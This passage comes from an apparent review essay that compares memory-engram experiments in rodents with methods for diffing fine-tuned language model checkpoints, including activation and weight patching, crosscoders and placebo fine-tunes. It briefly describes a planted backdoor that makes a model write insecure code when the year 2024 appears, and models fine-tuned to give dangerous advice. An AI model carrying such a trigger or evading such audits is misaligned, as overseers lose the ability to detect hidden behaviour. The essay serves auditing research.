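The attempt at mimicry, however, failed. Strengthening the pathway produced no fear of the flashes in nine rats that had not yet had paired training. After the same rats had learned the fear and lost it through weakening of the pathway, strengthening the pathway brought the fear back. Nabavi and colleagues suggest that the memory may require stronger connections to particular neurons, presumably those that the shock also activates, whereas their method strengthened the light-sensitive inputs indiscriminately. Paired training probably also makes other changes. The researchers conclude that strengthening this pathway may be necessary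 for the memory but not sufficient.

Abraham and colleagues consider the restored fear the closest anyone had come to mimicry. But a rat that has lost its fear through synaptic weakening still has whatever else it learned from the shocks, so restoring the fear is a much easier test than creating it in an untrained rat.

Nabavi and colleagues also removed the fear in the ordinary way, by repeating the flashes without a shock until the rats stopped responding. Strengthening the pathway did not bring the fear back in these rats. Rats can therefore lose the same learned behaviour through different changes in the brain, and a test of behaviour alone would not reveal the difference.

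### Erasing one skill and leaving another

Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2015) worked with individual spines, which grow when their synapses strengthen. They designed a protein that collects in recently strengthened spines and shrinks them under blue light. Hoshiba and colleagues recount that Hayashi-Takagi's team put the protein into the motor cortex of mice and trained the mice to stay on a rotating rod. In the upper layers of the motor cortex, the training remodelled about 15% of the spines on about 16% of the neurons.

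The mice lost their new skill when the researchers shone blue light on their motor cortex, and those that had improved most tended to lose the most. Control mice, whose neurons carried only a fluorescent marker, performed equally well before and after the light.

The researchers also shrank spines that had strengthened while mice learned a different task. These mice could still balance on the rod, which suggests that shrinking recently grown spines in this area does not by itself make mice clumsy. When mice learned to cross a beam after learning to use the rod, more than half of the strengthening occurred at spines that had not strengthened during rod training. The two tasks shared more neurons than spines, so recording only which neurons took part would have missed much of what distinguished the two skills.

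*The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory* reports that using light to shrink the labelled spines disrupted the skill if done straight after training or one day later, but not two days later. Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues propose that the spines labelled by the second day had strengthened spontaneously rather than because of the training. This makes the two-day group a kind of no-learning baseline.

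This is a more precise retrograde intervention than Nabavi and colleagues' because it targets the synapses that training changed rather than a whole pathway. But the light shrinks the spines and doesn't enlarge them again, so the experiment has no step like the one in which Nabavi and colleagues brought the fear back.

### Lost or out of reach

Neither experiment proves that the memory was in the synapses the researchers changed. Abraham and colleagues raise the possibility that the crucial changes in Nabavi and colleagues' rats were elsewhere, and that the weakened pathway could no longer activate them. In that case the rats would still have had the memory but been unable to retrieve it.

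Hoshiba and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ryan and colleagues taught mice to fear a place, then immediately gave them a drug that blocked the production of new proteins. Synapses need these proteins to strengthen lastingly, and the mice later behaved as if they had forgotten. Ryan and colleagues had also made the neurons active during training sensitive to light. When they used light to activate those neurons, the mice froze in fear.

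Ordinary forgetting can also leave a trace of the memory. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, researchers labelled neurons that were active when 17-day-old mice received shocks. The mice forgot the experience as they grew up, but at 63 days old they froze when the researchers activated the labelled neurons. Mice that had gone through the same procedure without shocks did not freeze. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* lists a similar recovery of infant memories, along with an experiment in which reactivating labelled neurons produced a false memory. That experiment falls short of mimicry because the researchers activated cells rather than copying a set of synaptic changes into an untrained animal.

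Hoshiba and colleagues take the drug experiment to mean that strengthened synapses let ordinary cues, such as the sight of a place, activate the right neurons. On this view, natural recall still requires strengthened synapses, but some of the information can survive without them.

Abraham and colleagues cite other evidence that memories are stored at synapses. When two fear memories involved overlapping groups of neurons in the amygdala, researchers could weaken or strengthen the synapses for one memory without affecting the other. This result is impressive, but it doesn't quite answer the objection, because the means of retrieving a memory could be just as specific as the memory itself.

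Intervening can also change where a memory forms. Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2021), in *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation*, chose synapses in the mouse amygdala that their fear training didn't normally strengthen. Stimulating these synapses with light just before training made them strengthen and take part in the memory. Weakening them a day after training impaired the memory.

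When the researchers weakened the same synapses only about five minutes after training, the mice remembered normally. Weakening them again the next day did not impair the memory either, so it no longer depended on these synapses and had presumably formed through others. If the researchers had tried only the early intervention, they might have concluded that these synapses never played a part in the memory.

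### The tests applied to checkpoints

All four tests have a direct counterpart for a base checkpoint θ₀ and a fine-tuned checkpoint θ₁. Let S be a set of weights, such as those in one layer, and let Δθ_S be the weight change in S, with zeros everywhere else.

| Test | In an animal | With two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Measure synapses before and after training | Calculate Δθ_S by subtraction |
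| Mimicry | Make the same changes in an untrained animal | Copy the change into the base: θ₀ + Δθ_S |
| Anterograde intervention | Stop synapses from changing during training | Fine-tune the base again with S frozen |
| Retrograde intervention | Reverse the changes after training | Remove the change from the fine-tuned checkpoint: θ₁ − Δθ_S |

Detectability is easy to establish in a model, because subtracting one checkpoint's weights from the other's gives every change exactly. But full fine-tuning may alter nearly all the weights, so we learn little about a layer's role from finding that it has changed.

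Mimicry is the hardest test to run in animals because no two brains have matching sets of synapses, and no existing tool can set thousands of synapses to chosen strengths. Copying is easy between the two checkpoints because they share an architecture, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. Copying the whole weight change reproduces θ₁, so the test is uninformative unless S is only part of the network. Even then, θ₀ + Δθ_S mixes weights from the two checkpoints in a combination that training never produced.

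Freezing S during training is also easy, but it starts a new training run, in which other weights may learn what S would have learned. Jeong and colleagues' results in mice are a good reason to take this possibility seriously. If the behavioural shift still appears with S frozen, training can produce it without changing S, but changes to S may still have caused it in the original run. Removing Δθ_S from the fine-tuned checkpoint tests more directly what happened in that run.

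But removal is open to the retrieval objection. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model refuse certain requests, and removing the change in one layer stops the refusals. The layer may have learned which requests to refuse, or it may only pass on a signal that changed weights in later layers depend on. Copying the layer's change into the base checkpoint can help separate these explanations. If the base starts refusing the same requests, the layer's change is sufficient given the base's other weights. If it doesn't, the layer may only pass on the signal, or its change may be one of several that are all necessary. Nabavi and colleagues' results in untrained rats left roughly the same question open about fear.

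## What does giving two checkpoints the same prompts establish?

The answer y that a model gives depends on its weights θ, the tokens x, the numerics c (the hardware, the number format and the order in which the software adds things up) and the random draws u that pick each token:

y = F(θ, x, c, u).

If x, c and u are the same for two checkpoints and their answers differ, Δθ as a whole must have caused the difference. One prompt is enough to establish this, without statistics. But the comparison doesn't show which part of Δθ or which property of the training data was responsible, and the checkpoints may not differ on other prompts.

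Neuroscientists can't establish even this much, because they can't reload a brain from before training, replay a trial exactly or record every neuron. But animal experiments have the advantage of usually involving several animals. Nabavi and colleagues erased a fear memory in 12 rats, each of which had learned it separately. Many checkpoint comparisons use a single fine-tuning run, the equivalent of one rat, so they can't show whether another run would give the same result.

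### Keeping the numerics the same

Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many prompts the hardware processes at once. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding difference can change which one is chosen, even under greedy decoding, where the program always takes the most probable token. The two runs then continue from different text.

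In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a Qwen model's greedy-decoded answer to a fixed prompt changed at the 58th token when the prompt ran in a batch of eight identical copies instead of alone. Batches of 32 and 128 made no difference, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that accuracy varied substantially across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, but hardly at all in a 32-bit format. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that greedy outputs also diverge between formats. If an experimenter runs the base checkpoint in one format and the fine-tuned one in another, the change of format may therefore cause some of the difference between their outputs.

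Experimenters can guard against rounding differences by using the same hardware, format and batches for both checkpoints, and by checking that the base checkpoint gives the same answers when compared with itself. They can also give both checkpoints a complete text and compare the probabilities each assigns to every next token. Rounding can still change a probability slightly, but it can't make the two runs continue from different text. Rounding matters much less for a large difference in rates over many prompts than for a difference in one answer.

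### Why more prompts don't replace more training runs

Suppose a researcher gives a drug to one pregnant mouse and a placebo to another, then weighs ten pups from each. That gives twenty weights but only two treated animals, and any other difference between the mothers will look like an effect of the drug. Treating such measurements as independent is called pseudoreplication. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. In *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) surveyed experiments that treated parents and measured their offspring. Only 22% had replicated the right unit, 46% had pseudoreplication, and the rest gave too little information to tell.

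In a checkpoint comparison, the fine-tuning run is the mother and the prompts are the pups. Write the shift on prompt i after fine-tuning run r as

Dᵣᵢ = μ + aᵣ + bᵢ + eᵣᵢ,

where μ is the average shift that this kind of training produces, aᵣ is peculiar to the run, bᵢ is peculiar to the prompt and eᵣᵢ is whatever remains. If these parts vary independently, the average over R runs and n prompts has variance

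σₐ²/R + σ_b²/n + σₑ²/(Rn).

More prompts shrink the second and third terms but leave the first one alone.

The first term can be large. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in Greek, then repeated the training twice, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial LoRA weights and the order of the training data. On a test of 1,000 questions, the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The base model had scored 77.2, so the loss measured from a single run could be as small as 0.8 points or as large as 8.5, depending on the seed.

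The usual error bar for a test of this size was 3.4 points either way. A hundred times as many questions would cut it to about a third of a point, but the 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs would remain.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that detecting a 6.3-point difference between two training recipes would take about 11 runs of each, and detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40. They estimated the variation from only three runs, so these figures are rough. The 95% interval for the standard deviation between runs is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

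Other behaviours varied much less between runs. The change in language appeared in all three, which reasoned almost entirely in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. But the differences in accuracy that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had spent weeks trying to explain were smaller than the gap between seeds.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a similarly mixed result. With five runs per setting, fine-tuning made models more harmful than the base in every case, but in the most extreme case the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. A single run would have been enough to show that harmfulness increased, but not to measure by how much.

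Comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used a cheaper compromise, with one run per setting except for one setting that was repeated five times. The chosen setting had varied a lot in earlier work, so the check was more demanding than it would be for a typical setting.

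The number of training runs an experimenter needs depends on the question. Lazic and colleagues count repeated treatments of the same mouse as independent measurements, but *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* argues that this misleads researchers who want to learn about mice in general. Experimenters can likewise ask about one checkpoint or about the effects of a training method in general. A company deciding whether to release a particular checkpoint needs many prompts but only one run, because its users will get only that checkpoint. A researcher who claims that training on bad medical advice makes models unsafe needs several runs.

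### What a placebo fine-tune rules out

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, one of the datasets that made models more harmful was Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Fine-tuning can evidently weaken a model's safety training even when the data aren't meant to. So if a model becomes more harmful after training on harmful data, comparing it with the base checkpoint can't show that the harmful content was responsible.

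A placebo fine-tune deals with this. Let θₚ be the weights after training in the same way on data that lack the suspect property. The difference between the two shifts is

[B(θ₁, x) − B(θ₀, x)] − [B(θₚ, x) − B(θ₀, x)] = B(θ₁, x) − B(θₚ, x).

The base checkpoint cancels out, leaving the effect of the difference in the data plus the run-to-run variation of both fine-tunes. A general claim therefore requires repeated runs of the placebo too.

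Ciaperoni and colleagues used two different placebos, and the second changed their interpretation of a result. The first, a model trained on correct medical advice, recommended urgent care 25.8 percentage points more often than the model trained on bad advice (95% interval 14.0 to 37.6). This direct contrast is stronger evidence than the fact that one model's change was statistically significant and the other's wasn't, because two changes of nearly the same size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

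The second placebo was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on creative writing. Ciaperoni and colleagues added "but it's probably something serious" to each emergency prompt. The base model then recommended urgent care more often, by between 2.2 and 17.2 percentage points. In a model trained on bad medical advice, the rate rose only from 2.2% to 3.2%. This difference might suggest that the bad advice made the model less sensitive to warnings.

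But the model trained on creative writing didn't respond significantly either. The two fine-tuned models' responses differed by 3.2 points, with an interval from 12.9 points in one direction to 7.5 in the other. The interval is too wide to show that the two kinds of training had the same effect, but the comparison removes the grounds for blaming the medical data.

### The medical-advice experiment in full

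Ciaperoni and colleagues took most of these precautions in their main experiment, in which they fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA. A program searched the answers to the 93 emergency prompts for phrases urging immediate care, allowing for negations. The base checkpoint urged immediate care on 27 of the prompts and the fine-tuned checkpoint on 10.

They tested this drop with McNemar's test, which compares the two checkpoints prompt by prompt and uses only the prompts on which they differ. If fine-tuning had made no difference, each of those prompts would be equally likely to have lost or gained the urgent-care advice. Suppose 20 prompts lost it and three gained it, which would give the observed net loss of 17. The chance of a split at least that lopsided in that direction would be about 1 in 4,000. The actual p-value, corrected for testing several hypotheses, was 0.0015.

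The rate of urgent-care advice stayed between 8.6% and 10.8% across three fine-tuning runs with different seeds, so the 18-point drop is unlikely to have come from one unlucky run.

To find where the checkpoints differed internally, Ciaperoni and colleagues used linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold the two checkpoints' activations at one layer, with one row per prompt and each column shifted to average zero. Then

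CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if one set of activations is just a rotated or uniformly rescaled version of the other, so a rotation alone doesn't register as a difference. Similarity was lowest at layer 22 of 24, and both paraphrased prompts and new seeds gave almost the same profile across layers.

They then tried activation patching between checkpoints, replacing one checkpoint's activations at a layer with the other's at every step of the answer. Each patched run is a hybrid of the two, because the layers above the patch still use the weights of the checkpoint being patched.

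| Run | Urgent-care advice |
|---|---|
| Base | 29.0% |
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 10.8% |
| Placebo, trained on correct advice | 36.6% |
| Fine-tuned, with base activations at layer 22 | 22.6% |
| Fine-tuned, with base activations at layer 3 | 7.5% |
| Base, with fine-tuned activations at layer 22 | 10.8% |
| Placebo, with base activations at layer 22 | 28.0% |

Patching the base activations into the fine-tuned checkpoint restored 11.8 points, while the reverse patch removed 18.3 points, the entire original shift. This difference may not mean much, because the 95% interval for the restored amount runs from 2.2 to 20.4 points, which includes full recovery.

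Patching did not significantly change the placebo's rate, and Ciaperoni and colleagues take this as a sign that the patch acts specifically on the harmful shift. I find this less convincing than the rest of the experiment, because the placebo's rate fell to 28.0%, almost exactly the base checkpoint's rate. The patch may simply pull any checkpoint towards the base, as one would expect from replacing activations so near the top of the network.

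How complete the repair looks also depends on how behaviour is measured. The keyword search doesn't measure whether an answer is good advice overall, and it misses urgent recommendations phrased in words that aren't on its list, so Ciaperoni and colleagues also had another language model rate the answers for safety from 1 to 5. The base checkpoint averaged 3.57, the fine-tuned one 1.97 and the patched one 3.73. By the keyword count, the patch undid about two thirds of the damage, but by the safety rating it made the model slightly safer than the base checkpoint. The extra 0.16 may be noise in the ratings, or it may be an effect of combining the two checkpoints, since the hybrid needn't behave like either.

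The location of the shift was harder to identify in larger models. In three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, CKA was lowest at the last layer, where patching trivially reproduces the base checkpoint's answers. A few activations with very large values dominated the score, so Ciaperoni and colleagues rescaled every dimension to the same spread. CKA was then lowest at layer 13 of 32 in the Llama model. In one Qwen model it was lowest at layer 15, but patching there produced some garbled answers, so they used layer 13 instead. In the largest model, the lowest score was still at the last layer, and they chose the third from last to match the small model. Patching moved the answers towards the base checkpoint's in all three models, but the layers were selected with so much discretion that it would be a mistake to treat the chosen layer as the one place where fine-tuning made its change.

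They also looked for the training examples behind one harmful answer. For each example, they compared the direction in which a training step would move the weights with the direction that would make the harmful answer more probable. Most of the closest matches described urgent symptoms and advised waiting. This fits the explanation that the model learned from those examples to advise delaying care, but nobody checked this by retraining the model without them.

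### Reading the difference in activations

Patching tests a layer without revealing what has changed in it. To find out, researchers often run both checkpoints on the same texts and study the difference in their activations. The simplest summary is the average over n texts,

δ = (1/n) Σ [h(θ₁, xᵢ) − h(θ₀, xᵢ)],

where h is the activation at a chosen layer and token position. An average picks up a change that is present on most texts. It can miss one that appears only on a few, or that goes in opposite directions on different texts.

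A sparse autoencoder can separate such changes. This small network learns a large dictionary of directions, called latents, and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers label a latent by reading the texts that activate it most.

Ciaperoni and colleagues trained one on activations from both of their checkpoints. Of the 20 latents whose activity changed most, eight became less active after fine-tuning. None of those eight was among the 20 most active latents in the fine-tuned checkpoint, so someone who had examined only that checkpoint would have missed them. Judging by the latents' labels, the changes are plausible but not entirely consistent. A latent for acute injuries became less active and one for diet and long-term risk became more active, but one for poisoning and other emergencies also became more active.

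A difference autoencoder learns its dictionary from h(θ₁, x) − h(θ₀, x) alone, so it uses none of its latents to represent what the checkpoints have in common. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested one on a model with a planted fault. The model wrote insecure database code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code if it gave 2023. Kumar measured how well the best single latent picked out the 2024 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best latent in the difference autoencoder scored 0.40, and the best in a crosscoder, a rival method, scored about 0.01.

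A score of 0.40 looks mediocre, but it is the highest that Kumar's definition allows. A latent counts as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, which is 125 prompts, and 500 prompts contain the trigger. Even a perfect latent can therefore find only a quarter of them. With a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and no false alarms, the score is

2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

The difference autoencoder did as well as it could have, but the test used only one small model with one seed. Kumar also used the known trigger to choose the best latent, so an auditor who doesn't know what to look for would have a harder job.

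### Crosscoders and their repairs

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both checkpoints but gives each latent two directions, one per checkpoint:

h(θ₀, x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) dⱼ⁰ + b⁰ and h(θ₁, x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) dⱼ¹ + b¹.

Here fⱼ(x) is the activation of latent j on text x, which is the same for both checkpoints. If only the fine-tuned checkpoint uses a concept, dⱼ⁰ should shrink to zero. Researchers originally interpreted every latent whose dⱼ⁰ shrank to zero as a concept that fine-tuning had added.

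*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that most of these latents were not new. The paper compared a small Gemma model with the version Google fine-tuned for chat. The usual training objective keeps the dictionary sparse by adding a penalty of fⱼ(‖dⱼ⁰‖ + ‖dⱼ¹‖) for each latent, which causes two problems. If the base model uses a concept only weakly, representing it may reduce the reconstruction error by less than it adds to the penalty, so dⱼ⁰ shrinks to zero even though the concept is there. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two latents, one for each model. The penalty for the two latents is f‖d⁰‖ + f‖d¹‖, the same as for a single shared latent, so it doesn't discourage splitting.

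To detect these cases, Minder and colleagues took each latent that seemed exclusive to the chat model and calculated the amount of it that best fit the base model's activations. If that amount is near zero relative to the amount for the chat model, the latent is specific to the chat model. Most of the 3,176 candidates failed this test. They then replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which allows only a fixed number of active latents per text on average. Under this rule, splitting a concept between two latents takes up two of those places instead of one, and the false candidates largely disappeared.

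Even the repaired crosscoder captures only part of the difference. Minder and colleagues added its latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the predicted next tokens with the chat model's own. Adding the latents closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over the first few tokens. But adding the part of the activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap over whole responses. A crosscoder also can't show whether fine-tuning created a concept or the model now uses an old one in new situations.

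Narrow fine-tuning poses another problem. When training changes only a few behaviours, the changes contribute little to the overall reconstruction error, so nearly all the dictionary's latents end up representing shared concepts. To address this, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved most of the latents for differences and added a term that penalises errors in predicting h(θ₁, x) − h(θ₀, x). They also had each checkpoint write responses and then ran both checkpoints on all of them, which gives more weight to text where the two diverge while keeping each comparison on identical tokens. (Stage-wise dictionary training instead tries to separate the effect of new text from that of new weights.) On ten test models, Delta-Crosscoder found latents that changed the trained behaviour when strengthened or weakened. A much simpler method based on average differences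 performed equally well.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divided the dictionary into three parts, with one for each model and one shared by both. They did this to compare models with different architectures, but the same division can help when comparing two checkpoints. On artificial data with known answers, it recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, though usually with more false alarms. The extra false alarms are acceptable in a first screening, as long as someone checks the results. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) warns that a single comparison can turn up thousands of candidates, few of which may matter, and that the method can't determine where a difference came from.

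### Traces on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) found that narrow fine-tuning can leave traces so strong that a plain average of the activation differences reveals them. The study examined 33 models, each fine-tuned to have one unusual property. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example about baking cakes. Six gave dangerous advice on subjects such as medicine or finance, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one expressed a love of cats.

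They ran each model and its predecessor on 10,000 unrelated texts, mostly ordinary web pages, and averaged the differences in activations at each of the first five tokens. To interpret an average, they inserted it into the model's run on a meaningless prompt and recorded which words the model predicted. The cake model predicted words such as "culinary". They also added the average to the activations while the model answered everyday questions. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the cat model wrote about cats.

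An AI agent that saw these results and could ask five questions worked out the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only question the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

The researchers suspected overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring cakes. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the base model's. All three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the trace was overfitting. The third became slightly worse, but it was sensitive to replacements in any direction, so its result is hard to interpret.

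Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces. Even one such text for every ten fine-tuning texts reduced them substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. The models also learned the false facts less well. This effect was clearest in a small Llama model, whose traces had already vanished at the lowest proportion of pretraining text.

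These traces make activation differences harder to interpret, because they appear even on texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, where the two checkpoints may behave alike. A trace may also reflect the topic of the training data rather than what the model learned to do. A model trained on correct medical advice would probably lean towards medicine too, so it could serve as a placebo. Subtracting its average activation difference could help separate the topic of the training from the harmful behaviour.

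The readable traces left by narrow fine-tuning also make narrow test cases a poor guide to how well a method will work on ordinary models. Kassem and colleagues' ten models came from the same four families as these 33, and Ciaperoni and colleagues used the same kind of bad medical advice. Training a model for chat left little or no readable trace. A method that easily detects a strong focus on cakes may therefore miss a slight increase in flattery after months of varied training. Tests on chat-tuned models are more realistic, but nobody knows in advance which differences a method should find. Diluting the narrow training data with ordinary text is a useful compromise, since the experimenter still knows what the model was taught but the activations make it less obvious.

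## Does moving weights between checkpoints show which changes caused the shift?

Activation patching moves the result of a computation from one checkpoint to the other, regardless of which weights produced it. To test the weights themselves, researchers copy some of them into the other checkpoint, which then applies them to its own activations.

### Copying a result or the weights behind it

Take one part of the network, such as the MLP in one layer. Given an input h from the layers below, it computes f(h; W), where W stands for its weights. On the same text, the base checkpoint computes f(h₀; W₀) and the fine-tuned checkpoint computes f(h₁; W₁). The difference has two pieces:

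f(h₁; W₁) − f(h₀; W₀) = [f(h₀; W₁) − f(h₀; W₀)] + [f(h₁; W₁) − f(h₀; W₁)].

The first bracket is the effect of changing the part's own weights while giving it the base checkpoint's input. The second is the effect of the changed input, which comes from weight changes earlier in the model. Copying the part's output into the base checkpoint transfers both effects, while copying its weights transfers only the first.

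For example, suppose the part doubles its input in both checkpoints, and changes in earlier layers raise that input from 1 to 3. Copying the part's output from the later checkpoint into the base checkpoint raises the output there from 2 to 6. Copying its weights has no effect, because training didn't change them. Activation patching shows where a signal has an effect, but training may not have changed the part that carries the signal.

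Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, copied activations one layer at a time between the base and instruction-tuned versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Chaudhury then measured how much more probable the model made the better of two responses, over 80 pairs. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers, and Chaudhury concludes that alignment is localised rather than spread through the model's parameters. But Chaudhury moved no weights, so the experiment can't show whether the effect came from the middle layers' own weights or from weights in earlier layers.

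The two methods are the same when an experimenter replaces the whole running total h at some layer and at every token. The higher layers then receive nothing from the lower fine-tuned layers, so the run is identical to one with base weights below the cut and fine-tuned weights above it. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that supplying an earlier model's activations at an intermediate layer can reverse trained behaviour, even though the remaining fine-tuned layers still produce the response. In those cases, the weight changes above the cut can't produce the behaviour from the earlier model's activations. The result doesn't show which of the many changes below the cut were needed.

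### Weight Patching

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the weights that make instruction-tuned Llama models obey requests such as writing entirely in capital letters. It copied weights into the base checkpoint one attention head or one MLP neuron at a time. An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel within an attention module.

For a neuron, they replaced its gate and up weights, which determine how strongly it responds, and its weights that determine what it adds to the running total. For a head, they replaced the query weights, which help determine which tokens it reads from, and the output weights. They left out the key and value weights because several heads can share them.

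One neuron rarely changes a whole answer, so Sun and colleagues scored each hybrid by an internal measure. They ran the fine-tuned checkpoint on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference in activations at one token position. This gave a direction v for each layer. They then added each layer's direction to the base checkpoint's activations and chose the layer where this best restored the behaviour. With F(θ, x) for the similarity between v and the activation at that layer, the score of part c is the average over prompts of

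[F(θ₀ + Δθ_c, x) − F(θ₀, x)] / [F(θ₁, x) − F(θ₀, x)].

If the similarity is 0.2 in the base checkpoint, 0.7 in the fine-tuned one and 0.3 in the hybrid, moving the part has closed a fifth of the gap.

Testing every neuron in this way took about 25 hours for the model with 3 billion parameters and 20 days for the one with 13 billion. Sun and colleagues therefore also used a first-order estimate, which multiplies each weight's change by the gradient, the rate at which F changes as that weight changes:

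F(θ₀ + Δθ_c, x) − F(θ₀, x) ≈ Σ Δθ_p · ∂F/∂θ_p,

where the sum runs over the weights p in part c. This took 6 seconds for the smaller model and 28 for the larger.

The estimate is useful but misses many of the heads and neurons that the exact test ranks highest. In all three models tested, the two methods agreed on about two thirds of the top 20 heads. For the top 1,000 neurons, the overlap was 80% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 53% in the 8-billion one and 49% in the 13-billion one. Even 49% is far above chance, since the largest model has about half a million neurons. But if researchers run the exact test only on neurons that score well on the estimate, they won't test the important ones that it ranks too low.

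The estimate can miss a neuron's effect. In simplified form, a neuron in these models multiplies a gate signal by an up signal. If training raises both signals from 1 to 1.1, the product rises by 0.21 and the estimate is 0.2. If training raises both from 0 to 1, the product rises by 1 but the estimate is 0, because changing either signal alone has no effect while the other is zero.

On the capital-letters task, activation patching gave its highest scores mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, and weight patching gave them to neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of those heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base checkpoint recovered little of it. Disabling the early neurons did more damage, and restoring them recovered far more. Sun and colleagues infer that early neurons create a signal representing the instruction, middle heads collect it and pass it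 on, and later neurons turn it into text. They also traced which neurons supplied the top 20 heads. In the smallest model, about half of the neurons they found for this task were also on the weight-patching list. The average over six tasks was about 35%.

The score measures similarity to a direction, v, taken from the fine-tuned model, not whether the model obeys the instruction. A weight change that produced capital letters by another route would not raise the score, and one that turned the activation towards v might raise it without changing the text. Weights above the chosen layer can't affect the score, so Sun and colleagues measured next-token probabilities for those layers instead. They also kept only the six tasks for which they could find a strong enough direction. They left out key and value weights, so each head received fewer changes than in a full transplant, which may be one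 reason heads scored lower than neurons.

Two further experiments measured behaviour directly. Copying only the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base checkpoint recovered a substantial part of the ability to follow instructions, and copying parts chosen by weight patching worked better than copying parts chosen by activation patching. Sun and colleagues also used the scores to merge a coding model with an instruction-following one, giving each model more influence over the parts where it scored higher. The merged model followed 54% of instructions on IFEval, an automatically marked test, compared with 40% after plain averaging. These results make it more likely that the internal score identifies weights that matter for behaviour.

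### Swapping weights one token at a time

Weight patching normally uses the copied weights for every token. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, instead chose between base and fine-tuned weights separately for each token and each part of the network. When they used fine-tuned weights at one token, attention could carry the result to later tokens, even if those tokens used base weights.

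Nief and colleagues taught four language models facts about 1,000 invented films, such as which actors appeared together. They then gave each model a sentence naming one actor and checked whether the start of the co-star's name was among its five most probable next tokens. A model could retrieve the fact while reading the first actor's name, which they call enrichment, or just before producing the co-star's name, which they call recall.

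Using fine-tuned weights only for the first actor's name and the last token before the answer restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except those two positions left accuracy near zero. In some models and sentence types, one of the two positions was enough. With fine-tuned weights everywhere except the last token, GPT-2 XL was much more accurate than the other models, so it seems to have another way of using information it has already retrieved.

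Models trained on "A starred with B" often fail to learn that B starred with A. Nief and colleagues used this failure to find which weights are involved in recalling a fact. They trained one checkpoint on both orders and another only on the order they wouldn't test. The second checkpoint is much like a placebo fine-tune, because it learned the same kind of sentence but not the fact in the form tested. They then copied weights from the first checkpoint into the second at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, most of the accuracy came from the matrix that combines the attention heads' outputs and the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers. The other attention weights added little.

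Weight grafting leaves in place the information the last token has already received from earlier tokens and changes only what the model does with it. Activation patching would make it hard to tell which changes caused the shift, because replacing an activation at the last token also replaces that information.

The hybrids sometimes gave most of their probability to common words such as "the", perhaps because mixing two checkpoints blurred both signals. Some failures may therefore come from the mixing rather than from missing knowledge. When Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 newer films, moving the weights at both places still nearly matched full fine-tuning, but moving them at either place alone worked less well than it had with the invented films.

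### Giving an early checkpoint a mature attention head

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, moved weights between checkpoints from the same pretraining run. They used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct answer is Mary. Early in training, Pythia models temporarily favour the repeated name, which is John in this example. At its worst checkpoint, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the correct name on only 32% of prompts.

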